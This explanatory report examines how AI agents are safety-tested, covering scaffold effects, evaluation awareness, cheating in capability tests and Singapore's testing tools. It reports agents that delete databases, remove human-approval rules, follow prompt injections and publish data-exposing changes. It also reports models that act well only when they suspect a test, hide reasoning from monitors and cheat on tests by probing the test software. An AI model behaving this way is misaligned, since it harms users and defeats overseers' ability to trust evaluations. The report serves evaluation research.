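The reviewers' agreement with Anthropic depends mainly on the models' abilities being limited, which the old rule-out tests can no longer establish. Only four months earlier, METR's own hardest tasks had failed to find an upper limit for Mythos 5. If the next models are much more capable, the main reason for agreement disappears, leaving the safeguards and training, in which the reviewers had less confidence.

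Jurkovic and colleagues called their review relatively lightweight. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have blocked publication, but it removed nothing.

METR had much more access for its next assessment. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but said the models might plausibly have already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research. The public can't examine most of the evidence METR found most informative, because Anthropic redacted it to avoid helping other AI developers, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

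## AI agents assessed as if they were only language models

Even a test that is hard enough for the newest models can measure the wrong thing. Most safety benchmarks send a question to a base model and grade the text that comes back. An agent also opens files, changes records and sends messages, so it can cause harm even when its text is harmless. *Boiling the Frog* (Bisconti, Prandi and colleagues, 2026) describes how a coding agent from the software company Replit reportedly deleted a live database during a freeze on code changes, affecting the records of more than 1,200 executives and companies. A benchmark for toxic language or bias would not have revealed that risk.

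### Model, scaffold and environment

Bisconti and colleagues write an agentic system as

S = (M, H, E)

M is the model. H is the harness, also called the scaffold. E is the environment, which is whatever the agent can act on, such as a folder of files, a database or a website.

The three parts work in a loop. At turn t, the environment is in state sₜ. The scaffold turns part of that state into an observation oₜ and passes it to the model along with the conversation so far. The model returns text and sometimes an action request aₜ, such as a request to overwrite a file. The scaffold checks the request and blocks it or carries it out. An executed request may change the environment's state to sₜ₊₁, and the next turn starts from there.

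The model can only make requests, and the scaffold's rules determine what happens to them. A model that can't damage files in a read-only scaffold could wipe a server if it had an unrestricted command line. A safety score for M therefore applies to S only if adding H and E changes nothing important, and this has to be tested. Brundage and colleagues use the term "abstraction error" for assuming this without testing it.

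An agent can also look safe because it doesn't work. An agent that can't find the right record, for example, can't falsify it. Bisconti and colleagues call this a capability failure, as opposed to a safety failure, where the agent can operate the environment and uses that ability to do harm. A low rate of harm is weak evidence of safety unless the testers also report how often the agent completes ordinary work.

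### One request through a chat model and an agent

Suppose a loan officer wants to ask an applicant for the documents missing from her file. The officer pastes the checklist into a chat model, which drafts a letter, and the officer reads and sends it. The draft may ask for the wrong document or leave one out. But the model doesn't change the bank's records, and the applicant sees the mistake only if the officer misses it.

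Suppose the bank now gives the same model access to loan files, email and a memory of earlier tasks. The officer types a one-sentence request, and the agent carries out the task without further instructions.

| Step | Where the failure enters | New way to fail |
|---|---|---|
| The scaffold adds its standing instructions and saved notes to the request | H | A note about another applicant misleads the model |
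| The model asks to open a file, and the scaffold checks its permissions | M and H | The model picks the wrong customer's file, and the scaffold allows it |
| The applicant's uploaded documents reach the model | E and M | A document contains text posing as an instruction, and the model follows it |
| The model updates the checklist | M and E | It marks a missing payslip as received |
| The model sends the email | M and H | Private data goes to the wrong person, and nobody can recall it |
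| The scaffold saves a note for next time | H | A mistake carries over into later cases |

Security researchers call this kind of hidden instruction "prompt injection". A benchmark of letter-writing would miss every failure in the table, because the email could be well written even if the checklist was wrong.

Bisconti and colleagues therefore grade the files an agent leaves behind and ignore what it says about them. In one scenario, a user spends several turns on routine edits to a company's rules for releasing AI models, mentions a deadline, and then asks for a change that removes human approval. The agent fails if the file no longer requires approval. Across nine models and 1,403 scored cases, agents made the unsafe change 44.4% of the time. Claude Haiku 4.5 had the lowest rate, at 20.5%, and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite had the highest, at 92.9%.

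### What developers disclose

Buyers can rarely find out whether anyone has tested a whole agent. *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, by Staufer, Feng and colleagues, documented 30 prominent agents as of the end of 2025. It found no internal safety results for 25 of them and no information about third-party testing for 23. Only four had a system card about the agent itself: ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. That count is slightly uncertain, because a case study in the same paper mentions only two.

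These figures describe disclosure and don't show that 25 agents went untested. The index uses "none found" when its researchers found no public information and "none" when they confirmed that something was absent. Staufer and colleagues relied on public documents and correspondence with developers, and ran no tests of their own. They gave companies four weeks to correct their entries, but received substantive comments on only four of the 30 agents. Some of the other agents' developers may well show private test results to large customers.

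A buyer with only public information can't tell whether a test was run but not published or never run at all, and has no assurance in either case. The buyer can ask which it is. Developers had published capability benchmarks for nine of the 30 agents, often without safety results, so some developers could test an agent and publish the outcome.

### When the scaffold changes the question

Testing only the base model for safety would matter less if scaffolds made little difference. In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras (2026) tested how much difference they make, using six models from February 2026 and four benchmarks covering social bias, truthfulness, sycophancy (agreeing with users to please them) and whether models refuse the right requests. Each model answered the questions directly and through three scaffolds, which produced 60,112 scored answers. Gringras registered the hypotheses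 and analysis before collecting the data, but added the sycophancy benchmark in a later addendum.

| Set-up | How it works | Safe answers |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | The model answers the question | 75.9% |
| ReAct | The model reasons in steps and can use simple tools | 75.1% |
| Multi-agent | A second copy of the model criticises the draft | 75.0% |
| Map-reduce | The model splits the question, answers the parts separately and combines the answers | 68.6% |

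The first two scaffolds had almost no average effect. Map-reduce lowered the share of safe answers by 7.3 percentage points (95% interval 6.4 to 8.1), or about one extra unsafe answer in every 14.

Much of that drop may come from the answer format. Three of the four benchmarks are multiple-choice, and the map-reduce scaffold usually lost the answer options when it split a question. In a sample of traced runs, 75 of the 150 original inputs contained options, but only 8 of the 423 inputs to the copies working on the parts did. Without the options, the copies were in effect answering an open question, and the last step had to match their answers to the options.

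Gringras measured the effect of format separately by giving five models 220 questions in both multiple-choice and open-ended form. When the models answered in their own words, they scored 4.8 points higher on bias, 5.7 points higher on truthfulness and 19.6 points higher on sycophancy, but 9.2 points lower on MMLU, a general knowledge test. Some of these gaps may come from grading, because a fixed rule marked the multiple-choice answers and a language model marked the open-ended ones. A scaffold that gave every copy of the model the full question made almost no difference. The models got 772 of 1,100 multiple-choice answers right with or without it, and their open-ended totals differed by only six, 837 against 843.

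A more direct test put the missing answer options back into the map-reduce scaffold. On 200 bias and truthfulness questions, Claude Opus 4.6 gave 189 safe answers directly, 157 with map-reduce and 186 with the options restored. Three other models recovered between 40% and 66% of their losses, but Llama 4 recovered nothing. The new prompt also told the copies to consider the options, which may have helped by itself. Even so, most of Opus 4.6's loss seems to have come from the missing options. In a real product, a customer's request could lose a vital detail in the same way.

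The averages also obscure large differences between models. On the sycophancy questions, map-reduce lowered Opus 4.6's score by 16.8 points and raised Llama 4's by 18.8, so the average over the five models tested barely changed. Gringras found that the choice of scaffold explained only 0.5% of the variation in outcomes, against 15.1% for the choice of benchmark. Because opposite effects also cancel in that 0.5% figure, it does not show that scaffolds have little effect on individual models.

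These scaffolds were also much simpler than a commercial agent. ReAct had only a calculator, a scratchpad and a tool for searching the question's own text, and the study graded only answers, not actions. ReAct's near-zero result is therefore weak evidence about an agent with access to email. Another limitation is that Opus 4.6 helped build the software that tested it. When that model's results are excluded, the map-reduce drop shrinks to 5.6 points but remains clear.

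### When the scaffold changes refusals

Scaffolds can also weaken a model's refusals. *Do AI-for-Science Agents Preserve Model Safety?* (Lee, Sriram and Erichson, 2026) compared four GPT models on their own with the same models inside five scaffolds built for scientific research. It used 50 requests for help making a chemical more harmful. Each system received the requests as written, in two reworded forms, and through an adaptive attack, which keeps rewriting a request based on the system's earlier replies. The table gives the share of requests that got a harmful answer in at least one of three attempts.

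| System | GPT-5.2, as written | GPT-6-Luna, as written | GPT-5.5, adaptive attack | GPT-6-Luna, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 2% | 4% | 2% | 2% |
| CACTUS | 4% | 2% | 60% | 24% |
| ChemToolAgent | 20% | 4% | 60% | 26% |
| Biomni | 24% | 4% | 56% | 28% |
| STELLA | 2% | 2% | 54% | 30% |
| DrugAgent | 72% | 4% | 38% | 8% |

On its own, GPT-5.2 refused nearly all of the 50 plain requests, but inside DrugAgent it gave harmful answers to 36 of them. The newer GPT-6-Luna resisted plain requests in every scaffold but did worse in all five under the adaptive attack.

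Harmful answers became more common in 54 of the study's 80 comparisons and less common in 15, and their rate did not change in 11. Many of these changes amount to one or two requests out of 50 and could easily be chance. The pattern is much clearer for the adaptive attack, where the rate rose in 19 of 20 comparisons. The exception was GPT-5.2 with CACTUS, where it fell from 56% to 36%.

The evidence doesn't support the obvious explanation that the tools are responsible. When Lee and colleagues switched off Biomni's tools, GPT-5.5's rate under the adaptive attack went from 56% to 60%. Switching off STELLA's external tools or its memory changed the rate by only 2 points. The scaffold's instructions, the extra context or the repeated calls to the model could be responsible, but the experiment can't separate their effects.

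No chemist checked whether the harmful answers would work. GPT-5.5 acted as all three judges and was also one of the models tested, and the adaptive attack ran only once on each system. A second run could give somewhat different rates, but it is very unlikely to close the gap between 1 and 30 successful requests out of 50. A laboratory therefore shouldn't rely on GPT-5.5's own refusal rate when buying an agent built on it.

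### When the scaffold changes which model is safest

Bai, Duan and colleagues (2026) found in *HarnessRisk* that the safest base model may not make the safest agent. They gave agents 128 ordinary tasks in which some of the material, such as a web page or a configuration guide, contained a malicious instruction. They ran each task three times in a sealed environment. The table shows how often the attack succeeded for the four models that ran on all three scaffolds.

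| Model | OpenClaw | Nanobot | Hermes |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax M3 | 31.2% | 26.8% | 14.8% |
| GLM-5.2 | 54.7% | 12.6% | 23.8% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 54.0% | 37.3% | 65.4% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 80.9% | 55.2% | 65.6% |

A company that tested these models on Nanobot would choose GLM-5.2. If it then ran that model on OpenClaw, attacks would succeed more than four times as often, and MiniMax M3 would have been the better choice. GLM-5.2 completed 92.9% of the legitimate tasks on Nanobot, so inaction doesn't explain its low attack success rate there. Bai and colleagues suspect that scaffolds differ in how they show the model where text came from and who authorised it, but haven't shown that this is the cause.

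A language model graded the runs. Its verdicts on whether an attack had succeeded matched fixed checks in 89.7% of 360 sampled cases, so grading errors probably can't explain a 42-point gap. Smaller differences are less reliable, and GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro are effectively tied on OpenClaw.

The study also shows how testing a model's text can mislead. On OpenClaw, MiniMax M3 explicitly identified a security risk in 97.9% of runs, but the attack succeeded in 31.2%, so in at least 29% of runs the agent pointed out a risk and the attack still succeeded. The model would have scored nearly full marks on a chat test that asked it to spot suspicious instructions.

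The largest of these experiments, *V3AST-Bench* (Feng, Xiong and colleagues, 2026), tested coding agents built from 51 combinations of 11 models and five scaffolds on 212 risky tasks. Each task has a harmless twin that requires much the same work. A task counts towards an agent's safety score only if the agent passes the twin in all four runs, so agents mostly can't look safe just because they can't do the work. Software then checks for actual harm, such as whether a planted secret reached an outside server. An agent fails a task if any of its four runs causes harm, so the failure rates are higher than they would be for a single run.

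GLM-5.3 caused harm on 28.4% of tasks in Mini-SWE-agent, a very simple scaffold, and on 77.0% in OpenAI's Codex. In both scaffolds, it passed 96.2% of the harmless counterparts of these tasks. Codex's instructions tell the model to keep going until it has fully resolved the request, while Mini-SWE-agent's have no similar instruction. In one Codex run, the model Kimi-K3 noted that a change would expose customers' data and considered pausing, but then cited the scaffold's instruction to work autonomously and published the change. In another run, it interpreted the same instruction differently and stopped.

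The instructions are therefore a plausible cause, but probably not the only one. Kimi-K3's overall rate was 4 points higher in Codex than in Mini-SWE-agent, while GLM-5.3's was almost 49 points higher.

Feng and colleagues also conclude that the scaffold matters more for stronger models, because these models more often caused harm on a task in one scaffold but not in another. This conclusion is uncertain, partly because the two weaker models, both Qwen models, caused harm on at least 81% of tasks in every scaffold, which left little room for variation. The overall rates also don't show the pattern. On the three scaffolds that every model used, the weaker models' rates varied by 8 and 11 points, while the median for the nine stronger models was 5. For the stronger models, changing the scaffold may affect which tasks lead to harm more than how many do.

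The study ran Claude Code and Codex with their approval steps turned off, so the results don't describe how either product behaves in its stricter modes. The agents may also have detected that they were being tested.

### Too many combinations to test

Developers can fairly reply that nobody could test every combination. Suppose the bank is considering three models, three scaffolds and four sets of tools, with memory on or off. That makes 3 × 3 × 4 × 2 = 72 possible agents. If it could instead switch each of ten tools on or off separately, there would be 1,024 sets of tools and 18,432 possible agents.

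The experiment by Feng and colleagues took 86,496 runs and about 4,763 hours of running time, or roughly 1,700 runs and 93 hours for each combination. Many runs can happen at once, so testing one agent might take an afternoon. At that rate, testing 72 agents would take about 6,700 hours of running time, and testing 18,432 would take 1.7 million.

The results above suggest that the bank could go badly wrong if it tested one agent, then changed one part at a time and added up the differences. This would take 9 tests instead of 72, but it assumes that each part has a fixed effect. Moving Kimi-K3 from Mini-SWE-agent to Codex raised its rate of harm from 39.6% to 43.6%. Adding the same 4 points to GLM-5.3's 28.4% predicts about 32% in Codex, but the actual figure was 77.0%.

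However, the bank doesn't need all 72 results, since it will probably use only one or two agents and can test those. It could draw up a shortlist from existing results and run the full test only on the finalist. A later update adds one more test, and the bank can decide in advance which changes are big enough to require a retest.

So the objection is much stronger for developers of base models, whose customers build scaffolds the developers never see. It also applies to companies that sell tools for building agents, including many of the 13 business platforms in the AI Agent Index. They can't test an agent that a customer hasn't built yet. They could still publish results for a few common set-ups, and government institutes have already tested agents jointly. A developer's inability to test everything doesn't excuse the organisation that chooses one combination and gives it access to customers'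 files from testing it.

Some results carry over from one scaffold to another. In tests by Bisconti and colleagues, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite made the unsafe change in more than 90% of cases on all three scaffolds. Kimi K2.6 had the highest attack rate on every scaffold in HarnessRisk, although DeepSeek-V4-Pro almost matched it on Hermes. A very bad result is therefore a good reason to drop a model from the shortlist, but good results are less dependable. GLM 5.1 stayed between 20.6% and 23.4% on three scaffolds, while GPT-5.5 went from 2% to 60% when run in a chemistry agent.

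A result can also improve for the wrong reason. When Bisconti and colleagues moved GPT-5.3 Codex from their own scaffold to OpenAI's, the model's rate of unsafe changes fell from 23.1% to 3.8%. But the model also almost stopped making the harmless changes that users asked for, and its score on their combined measure of safety and usefulness fell from 68.5% to 0.6%.

Tests of the scaffold's own restrictions should carry over best. If the scaffold has no way to send email, no model can send one through it, and the bank can check that once rather than for each model. Lee and colleagues also recommend keeping the base model's result for comparison, since it helps show whether a fault came from the model or appeared only in the agent.

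The bank can reduce testing by giving the agent less to do. If a loan officer sends every email, the bank still has to test the drafts, but no longer has to measure how often the agent emails the wrong person without anyone noticing.

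## Safety tests that the model recognises as tests

The bank can test exactly the agent it plans to use and still get misleading results if the agent behaves better in tests than at work. Every behavioural test assumes that behaviour in the test predicts behaviour in use. That assumption is safe for a loan classifier as long as the test cases resemble real applicants. The classifier turns a row of data into a score, and a row from last year's files looks just like one from a customer waiting for an answer. It would treat the two differently only if someone had built it to, as Volkswagen did with diesel cars whose software detected emissions tests.

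A language model can tell a test from real use without anyone programming it to. Its training text includes research papers and news stories about AI tests, and a task gives it far more clues than a row of numbers does. A tester who wants to know whether the loan agent leaks private data might invent a company, create a dozen short files and leave a password where the agent will find it. A real bank's folders are larger and messier, and an agent doing real work rarely comes across a password so easily. A model that reasons about its situation may notice these differences and do what it thinks the testers want.

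### Recognising a test, saying so and acting on it

A model can recognise a test without writing that it has done so, and it can write this without changing its behaviour, so recognition, written mention and changed behaviour each need separate evidence.

The easiest way to check whether a model recognises a test is to search its written reasoning for remarks about tests, but this misses any awareness the model doesn't write down. Anthropic's system card for Mythos 5 describes the model's awareness of being tested as significant and "not always verbalized". Researchers look for unwritten awareness in the model's internal activity. The summary *Evaluation Awareness* reports that Anthropic did this for Mythos Preview and found that in about 29% of transcripts from the main behavioural tests, the model considered, but did not write, that it might be in a test.

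Remarks about tests can also become more common because a model refuses more often or words its refusals differently. Mythos Preview made about 30% more such remarks than Opus 4.6. Anthropic attributed the increase mostly to these two causes, and saw no large change in how the model reasoned about tests.

A tester can measure a model's ability to recognise a test by asking whether it is in one, but a model that answers correctly may never have considered the question while it was working. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) examined both this ability and whether models think about being tested unprompted. Working for the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), they placed four models in a simulated AI company as research assistants and checked whether the models would sabotage safety research.

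To learn whether a model's awareness of being tested changes its behaviour, researchers have to compare runs with and without that awareness. 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes a related comparison in which OpenAI found that its agents wrote much less reasoning after it told them that a monitor was watching. That experiment concerned monitoring, not testing, but it shows that observation can change what a model does.

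### The 96% finding

In one test from AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2 December 2026), a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation (a test of whether a model pursues the goals its developer intended). 凤凰网科技 reports that Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that evaluators were reading it.

The model didn't necessarily conclude that it was in a test in all of those cases, or behave differently because of it, and the figure comes from a single test. Still, the figure greatly weakens any good result from that test, as some arithmetic shows. Let a be the share of runs in which the model suspects a test, m₁ its rate of misbehaviour in those runs, and m₀ its rate in the rest.

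Measured rate = a × m₁ + (1 − a) × m₀

Suppose testers see no misbehaviour in 500 runs. By the approximation used earlier for the bank's summaries, they can be 95% confident that the measured rate is below about 0.6%. But if a is 0.96, only 20 of the runs show how the model behaves when it does not recognise the test, and zero failures in 20 runs is compatible with a rate of up to about 15%. This is the worst case, because it assumes that the other 480 runs reveal nothing about that behaviour. The testers would need to find out whether that assumption holds.

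Anthropic reported a lower figure for the same model, but it measured something different. In its audit, an investigator with tools for reading the model's internal activity reviewed each transcript, and a judge scored it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that the model internally treated the situation as a test and that this shaped a real choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that Mythos 5.2 reached that score in 43% of transcripts, against 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. The 43% is in one way more worrying than the 96%, because it counts cases where the model acted on its suspicion. But the score doesn't show whether the model chose to refuse, take more care or hide something.

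Anthropic acknowledges that this awareness affects its confidence in the model's safety. Its August risk report had already listed "Evaluation awareness may be more prevalent than we believe" as a limitation, and Jurkovic and colleagues doubted that the report's methods would detect a higher risk. cheema objects that for Mythos 5.2 the company offers almost no estimate of the direction or size of the effect on behaviour. This seems a fair complaint, because readers who learn only that Anthropic is less confident can't work out how much less confident they should be.

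Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, received two early versions of Opus 4.6 in late January 2026 and found no egregious misalignment. But the model mentioned being in a test so often that Apollo didn't think it could learn much about the model's alignment without substantial further experiments, according to both the system card quoted in *Igor Ivanov's Shortform* and the post *Where we are on evaluation awareness*. Anthropic released the model in February, which left little time for such experiments.

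### Cheating in capability tests

In a test of ability, it usually doesn't matter if the model knows it is being tested. A hacking exercise that asks for a hidden piece of text is obviously an exercise, and testers want the model to try its hardest. The result is misleading if the model holds back, or if it gets the answer in a way that doesn't require the skill being tested.

AISI studied the second problem in July 2026, in *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*. It defined cheating as going outside a task's scope or breaking its rules to reach the goal by an unintended shortcut. The definition doesn't require an intention to deceive, and AISI hadn't prompted any model to cheat. The models' attempts to cheat included looking up solutions online, attacking systems outside the task and probing the test software for the answer.

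Five models each made 475 attempts at AISI's hacking tasks, as The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* reports. The rates below come from The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*, and the intervals are based on the number of runs.

| Model | Runs with attempted cheating | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
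| GPT-5.4 | 14.1% | 11.0% to 17.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 12.6% | 9.6% to 15.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 11.4% | 8.5% to 14.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 9.1% | 6.5% to 11.7% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7.8% | 5.4% to 10.2% |

The gap between the top and bottom rows probably isn't due to chance, but neighbouring models are effectively tied. AISI found no clear link between capability and cheating, and thinks the details of each model's training matter more. A language model searched the runs for cheating and may have missed some, so the true rates could be higher.

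Suppose a model honestly solves 40 of 100 tasks and gets the answer to another 12 by cheating. If nobody notices, it scores 52%. If the testers count the 12 as failures, it scores 40%, although it might have solved some of them honestly if it had kept trying. If they drop the 12 tasks, it scores 40 out of 88, or 45%, which is too high if models tend to cheat on the tasks that are hardest for them. In a hacking test, breaking into the test software is itself a hacking skill, so giving it a zero could make a dangerous model look weak.

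The rates in the table describe attempts, so they don't mean that AISI's published scores are 8% to 14% too high. AISI's staff review transcripts by hand, and to the best of their knowledge, cheating hasn't affected any of its published results. But this review slows testing down and doesn't always make a result reliable. AISI says cheating significantly affected METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol.

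Questioning the model can't replace the review. When AISI asked models about their cheating, the models described it as wrong less than half the time. They often said it was allowed, perhaps because they had misunderstood the rules. Reading their written reasoning wasn't enough either, because models often cheated without reasoning about it in writing. Some considered whether an action would be cheating and then did it anyway.

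### Making tests harder to recognise

Testers of the most advanced models may have a duty to deal with models recognising tests. The EU's Code of Practice for such models requires testing methods that minimise the risk of a model deceiving its testers, including by deliberately underperforming, and safety margins that allow for limitations in the assessment (Apollo Research, 2026). Apollo Research names evaluation awareness as a challenge to these tests.

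The obvious fix is to make the scenario more realistic. A tester could give the loan agent thousands of ordinary files, several hours of dull work and a single chance to do something wrong. To check the realism, the tester could mix test transcripts with real ones and ask the model to sort them. If it does no better than guessing, the test is hard for that model to recognise, though a later model may detect something this one missed. Realistic scenarios also take a lot of work to build, so testers tend to have few of them. AISI lists the limited number of scenarios as a weakness of its own sabotage tests, and calls for more research on detecting and reducing evaluation awareness.

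Making tests realistic can also be dangerous. AISI used to leave internet access on in its hacking tests, and in nine of 43 runs Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The realism also failed to make the model take the situation seriously. In AISI's later replications, Mythos 5 frequently reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was targeting were part of the simulation.

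Another approach is to build tests from real conversations. With customers' permission, a developer can remove the names from past conversations and have the new model write the next reply. Because the conversations are real apart from the missing names, they don't look invented. This should work well for common faults such as bad advice, but not for rare and serious ones. If one conversation in 100,000 gives the model an opportunity to do serious harm, a sample of 10,000 has about a 90% chance of containing none. Agents are even harder to test this way, because once the new model acts differently from the old one, the records no longer show what would have happened next, and the tester has to simulate it.

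### Measuring what awareness does

Researchers can try to measure how much awareness of a test changes a model's behaviour, instead of hiding the test. The simplest experiment gives a model the same tasks with and without a sentence stating that this is a test. This works poorly if the model is already suspicious. Suppose it misbehaves in 5% of runs when it suspects nothing and never when it suspects a test. If it is suspicious in 96% of runs even without the sentence, it will misbehave in only 0.2% of runs without the sentence and in none with it. Most researchers would see no difference and wrongly conclude that awareness had no effect.

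Steering gets around this problem by changing the model's internal activity. Researchers look for the pattern that represents "I'm being tested", suppress it while the model works, and see whether behaviour changes. When Anthropic did this with Mythos Preview, the model behaved slightly worse. Suppressing the pattern in Opus 4.7 increased deception more than in earlier models. So some of the good behaviour in Anthropic's tests probably depended on the models recognising the tests, and the company had a way to produce the kind of estimate that cheema found missing for Mythos 5.2.

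The method is imprecise because the pattern may also represent related ideas, such as caution, and suppressing those could make a model behave worse for reasons unrelated to tests. Researchers can check whether any disturbance would have had the same effect by suppressing unrelated patterns of similar strength. Steering also requires access to the model's internals, so the bank can't do it with a model it rents.

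Without a good estimate of how much recognising a test changes a model's behaviour, even well-informed testers can disagree about what a result means. After the incident in AISI's tests, both AISI and Anthropic found that newer models behaved better than Mythos 5. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that they disagree on whether the cause was better training or greater awareness of being in a test. The cause matters to a buyer because only better training would make the newer models safer in real use.

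### Awareness without a change in behaviour

A test result can still be valid when the model knows it is being tested, if the model behaves the same way whether or not it believes it is in a test. cheema calls this property invariance. Anthropic asks for it in its written principles for Claude, which allow the model to say that it suspects a test but add that "it's also prudent to behave as if the consequences may be real".

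*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) advises evaluators to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even if the model reasons that the setting is simulated. Mythos 5 frequently carried out attacks that, when asked directly, it said would harm real people. Its belief that nobody would get hurt was therefore a poor excuse, and a model that makes this mistake in a test could also make it in real use. The researchers found similar results in models from other companies.

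The experts interviewed for *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, 2026) disagreed about whether tests that set up an opportunity to misbehave produce any meaningful evidence. A model might misbehave in such a test because it is playing along with what it takes to be fiction, and still behave well with real customers. But if testers dismiss every bad result for this reason while accepting the good ones, no model can fail the test.

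How well a good test result carries over to real work depends partly on how often the model suspects a test during that work, a figure that test reports seldom include. Take the model that misbehaves in 5% of runs when it doesn't suspect a test and never when it does. If it is as suspicious at the bank as in the test, it misbehaves in 0.2% of runs in both places, and the test was accurate. If it suspects a test in only 10% of its runs at the bank, it misbehaves in 4.5% of them, more than 20 times the rate in the test. The bank could get a rough idea of which case is closer by running a supervised trial on real loan files and searching the agent's reasoning for signs that it suspects a test, as long as the vendor lets the bank see that reasoning.

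## Singapore's successive testing tools

Singapore's government has published a series of testing tools since 2022, adding new ones as new kinds of AI system spread, whereas most of the cases so far concern an organisation with one outdated tool. Most of the Singaporean tools come from the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), a government agency, and its non-profit subsidiary, the AI Verify Foundation.

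### AI Verify

IMDA and Singapore's data protection regulator launched AI Verify on 25 May 2022, according to the timeline in AI Verify Foundation's *AI Verify Testing Framework*. It combined a checklist with a software toolkit that companies could run on their own systems. The toolkit accepted classifiers and models that predict a number, and tested them for fairness, explainability and robustness. AI Verify Foundation's *Standalone model vs Model pipeline*, part of the software's documentation, lists tables and images as the only supported data.

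Most of the tests in AI Verify's toolkit already existed. It packaged AI Fairness 360 and Fairlearn with the Adversarial Robustness Toolkit, which checks how a model handles unexpected input, and SHAP, which estimates how much each input contributed to a prediction (Future of Privacy Forum's *AI Verify*). Reusing free software presumably saved years of development, but AI Verify also had that software's limits, such as fairness tests that needed a list of predictions to compare.

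Ten companies had tried AI Verify or commented on it by its launch, according to the Ministry of Communications and Information's *Singapore launches worlds first AI testing framework and toolkit to promote transparency* (2022). The ministry warned that a tested system could still be biased or unsafe.

IMDA made the toolkit open source in June 2023, about six months after ChatGPT came out. AI Verify Foundation's *AI Verify Primer* (2023), a leaflet from that month, lists "Cannot test generative AI/LLMs" among the toolkit's limits. Few of the tools in earlier sections came with such a plain statement of scope. A company that read the leaflet knew not to use an AI Verify report as evidence about its chatbot.

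Version 2.0 of the toolkit still tests only table and image models (AI Verify Foundation's *AIVT 2.0 Features*). In May 2025 IMDA extended the checklist to generative AI, but a company can complete many of its checks by providing documents, such as a written policy on what to tell consumers, without running its system.

### Project Moonshot

The Foundation built a separate toolkit for language models. IMDA's *Singapore Launches Project Moonshot* (2024) announced it on 31 May 2024, 18 months after ChatGPT's release. Moonshot is free software that combines benchmarks with red teaming, in which people or other models try to provoke bad answers.

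AI Verify Foundation's *Run Starter Kit for LLM-based App Testing* gives an example in which the user picks a risk, such as data disclosure, and chooses how many prompts to send. GPT-4o judges the replies, and the software gives a grade from A to E. A company that sends only 20 prompts and sees no leak would presumably get an A on very little evidence.

### The Global AI Assurance Pilot

Testing a language model still leaves out the product built around it. In February 2025 IMDA and the Foundation launched a pilot that paired 17 organisations using generative AI with 16 specialist testing firms. According to AI Verify Foundation's *Assurance Pilot Main Report* (2025), the tester had to be external and had to test the whole application, not only the model. Proofs of concept didn't qualify. Sixteen of the 17 applications were already live, some with a limited group of users, so most of this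 testing came after people had started relying on the product.

Testers rarely found a suitable benchmark, except for offensive or harmful content in public-facing applications. Most deployers also had little historical data, so testers had to create their own test inputs. For an anti-money-laundering assistant, the firm Resaro took 100 ordinary queries and added missing values, wrong numbers and faulty logic. People reviewed results in 13 or 14 of the 17 cases, and language models judged results in about as many.

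An older metric sometimes still worked. The tester of an application that screened job candidates calculated impact ratios by sex, race and the two combined, much as New York requires.

The pilot produced good evidence about how to test applications but almost none about whether they were safe, because the organisers did not ask to see any test results. Outsiders therefore cannot learn how many of the 17 applications did badly, or whether some testers were stricter than others. Not asking for results probably made it easier to recruit companies.

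### A hospital's report summariser

AI Verify Foundation's *Medical Report Summarisation* (2025) describes one of the pilot's more careful tests. Changi General Hospital, a large public hospital in Singapore, had built an application that uses a version of Claude to extract eight facts, such as the number and size of polyps, from colonoscopy and tissue reports. The application then recommends follow-up based on American guidelines. The hospital hoped to use it widely without a person checking every summary. The hospital already scored the summaries with a popular open-source metric, but wasn't sure it could rely on the score.

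Hospital staff and medical experts prepared correct answers for about 100 anonymised past reports. SoftServe, the testing firm, wrote scripts to compare each extracted fact with the correct one. It also coded the guidelines as rules so that the scripts could check the recommendation. The work took the two teams around 30 hours.

This partly solves the problem that the bank had with its loan summaries, because the number of polyps has a correct value. Checking the facts also exposed errors that checking only the recommendation would have missed, because the application sometimes got a fact wrong but still gave the right advice. Suppose a patient has many polyps, one of them large, and either finding calls for an early follow-up. An application that miscounts the polyps will still recommend an early follow-up for this patient, but it may fail to do so for a patient whose many polyps are all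 small.

Accuracy on single facts can make the summaries look better than they are. If the application got each fact right 98% of the time and its errors were independent, about 15% of eight-fact summaries would contain at least one wrong fact (1 − 0.98⁸).

The hospital and SoftServe kept the actual results confidential. Even a perfect score on 100 reports would be compatible with errors in up to about 3% of reports overall, and 100 documents can't capture the variety of real ones, as the case study notes. The hospital also changed its prompt for the test so that the application returned the facts as structured data instead of its usual paragraph. Gringras's experiments showed that a change of format alone can change a model's answers, so the paragraphs doctors read may be slightly more or less accurate than the output SoftServe tested. I still think this was a good test for 30 hours' work,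 and much better than a general medical benchmark would have been.

### The starter kit and the framework for agents

IMDA released a draft guide to testing applications alongside the pilot's findings in May 2025. The final version, *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability*, followed in January 2026. It covers invented or inaccurate answers, undesirable content, data leakage, hostile prompts and bias in decisions. The draft's four risks, listed in AI Verify Foundation's *What's next?*, did not include bias. IMDA advises companies to set their own pass marks and to test the whole application first, then its components if something goes wrong.

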